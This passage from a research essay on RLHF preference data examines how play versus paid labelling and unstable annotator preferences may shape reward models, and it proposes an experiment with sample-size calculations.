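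But even one word in the question can change which of their views people report. A worker might enjoy an offensive response and still truthfully mark it as the more harmful of the two. If an Arena visitor voted for that response, the two labels would conflict even if both people had the same views.

People's beliefs about an AI system can also affect their choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities changed their preferences. Hobbyists who visit Arena to try unreleased models may well expect more of a chatbot than paid workers do.

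### How settled their preferences are

People's preferences between responses are often less stable than they appear in the datasets. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students in a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For each pair they judged, students rated both responses from 1 to 5 and also chose between them.

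The two methods gave the same result for a student only 60% of the time, counting no preference as a result. In 12% of cases, the student's preference reversed. Two different students choosing between the same responses agreed 59% of the time, so students were hardly more consistent with themselves than with each other. The gap is wider on a measure that allows for chance and near misses, at 0.50 for the same student and 0.40 for different students.

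The students also disagreed about different pairs under the two methods. The pairs that divided them most when they rated responses overlapped by only about a quarter with the pairs that divided them most when they chose between responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the responses. But no one repeated a task in the same format, so some of the changes may be due to students changing their minds.

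Ghafouri and colleagues found that people change their minds, sometimes by a lot. One PRISM participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. When participants rated nearly identical prompts and responses more than once, their scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. PRISM's sliders don't show a number, so a 15-point difference doesn't necessarily mean that someone would have chosen a different response.

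Wording also affected ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. The same person gave 0 to essentially the same request in different words. Across pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Careless clicking might explain some of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks.

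Random changes of mind, like random errors, pull results towards an even split, so they can't explain why two crowds make opposite choices. Inconsistency could still create a smaller bias. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, so a crowd with less settled views might look more permissive. Part of that gap may come from the scale, though, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

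Unstable preferences also make it more plausible that fun affects people's choices. Someone who forms an opinion on the spot relies on whatever comes to mind, and different things come to mind in a game than at work. If so, fun should affect choices most on contested questions, such as whether a joke is in good taste, and very little when one response is plainly better.

### An experiment that could settle it

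To isolate the effect of play, researchers would need to randomly assign people to play or to work for pay, then show both groups the same pairs of responses. Half of each group would choose privately, and the other half would know that other participants could see their names and choices. This would separate the effect of play from that of having an audience.

The researchers should recruit everyone from one pool before mentioning a game or a fee. Otherwise the game would attract different people than the fee would, as it may have done in the studies of accuracy. Both groups should see the same question, with a button for "no preference". The game should award points for finishing a round, never for choosing a particular response or matching a partner. The paid workers should know that nobody will reject their work because of which response they chose. A few pairs of responses should appear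 twice, to measure how often people change their minds.

The number of labels needed in each arm (play or pay) depends on the smallest difference worth detecting:

labels per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who choose a given response and d is the difference between the arms. The 1.96 limits the risk of detecting a difference when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If p is about 0.5, which requires the most labels, and d is 5 percentage points, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 labels per arm.

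That assumes that every label is independent, but labels from the same person tend to be alike. To allow for this, the researchers would multiply the total by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's labels. With 20 labels each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each arm then needs about 3,060 labels, from 153 people.

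| Labels per person | Correlation | Labels per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 3,060 | 153 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 9,340 | 94 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 7,540 | 377 |

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and a pilot study should measure it before the experiment. Collecting 100 labels from each person instead of 20 would triple the total number of labels needed, and the experiment would still need 94 people per arm. A game in which a few enthusiasts do most of the labelling would therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of labels spread across more people.

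The experiment needs 306 people, 153 per arm, and the same people can be used to measure the average effect of an audience. Detecting whether an audience changes the effect of play by 5 points would take about four times as many people, or roughly 1,220.

These totals apply to one feature at a time. Findeis and colleagues found that only 7% of Arena's pairs differed in whether a response refused. If the researchers drew pairs at random, they would need more than 20,000 labels per arm to collect 1,570 about refusals, so they should choose pairs that differ in the features they want to study.

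The largest gaps would be much easier to test. Arena and PRISM, for example, differ by 21 points on refusals. Detecting a 20-point difference takes about 100 independent labels per arm, a sixteenth as many as detecting a 5-point difference. A small experiment could therefore show whether labeling for fun produces a gap close to that size on refusals.

The researchers would then train one reward model on each arm's labels, using equal numbers of labels and the same base model, since the base model also affects a reward model's values. They should also split the paid labels at random and train a reward model on each half. If the play and paid models differ no more than these two, the difference may be due to chance. A few thousand labels might be too few to train a useful reward model, so this stage could require a larger experiment than the comparison of choices.

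Even a clear difference between the play group and the paid group could come from money as well as fun, so the researchers would need another group, paid to play the game, to separate the two. They should also ask everyone how much they enjoyed the task, because some paid workers might have as much fun as the players. A further group could choose whether to play or work. If the people who chose the game labelled differently from those assigned to it, the game would be changing the data by attracting particular people.

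Everyone would also judge responses to somebody else's prompts, whereas Arena's visitors judge responses to their own. Even if play made no difference, fun could still influence Arena's data through the questions people ask there.

A cheaper first step would be to pay people to judge pairs from Arena's existing data, giving them the same choice that Arena's visitors had and no other guidance. If the paid judges also favoured the more offensive responses, the prompts and responses would probably explain most of that gap. If they favoured the less offensive ones, the cause would have to be who the visitors are, their interest in their own requests, the lack of pay, or fun.
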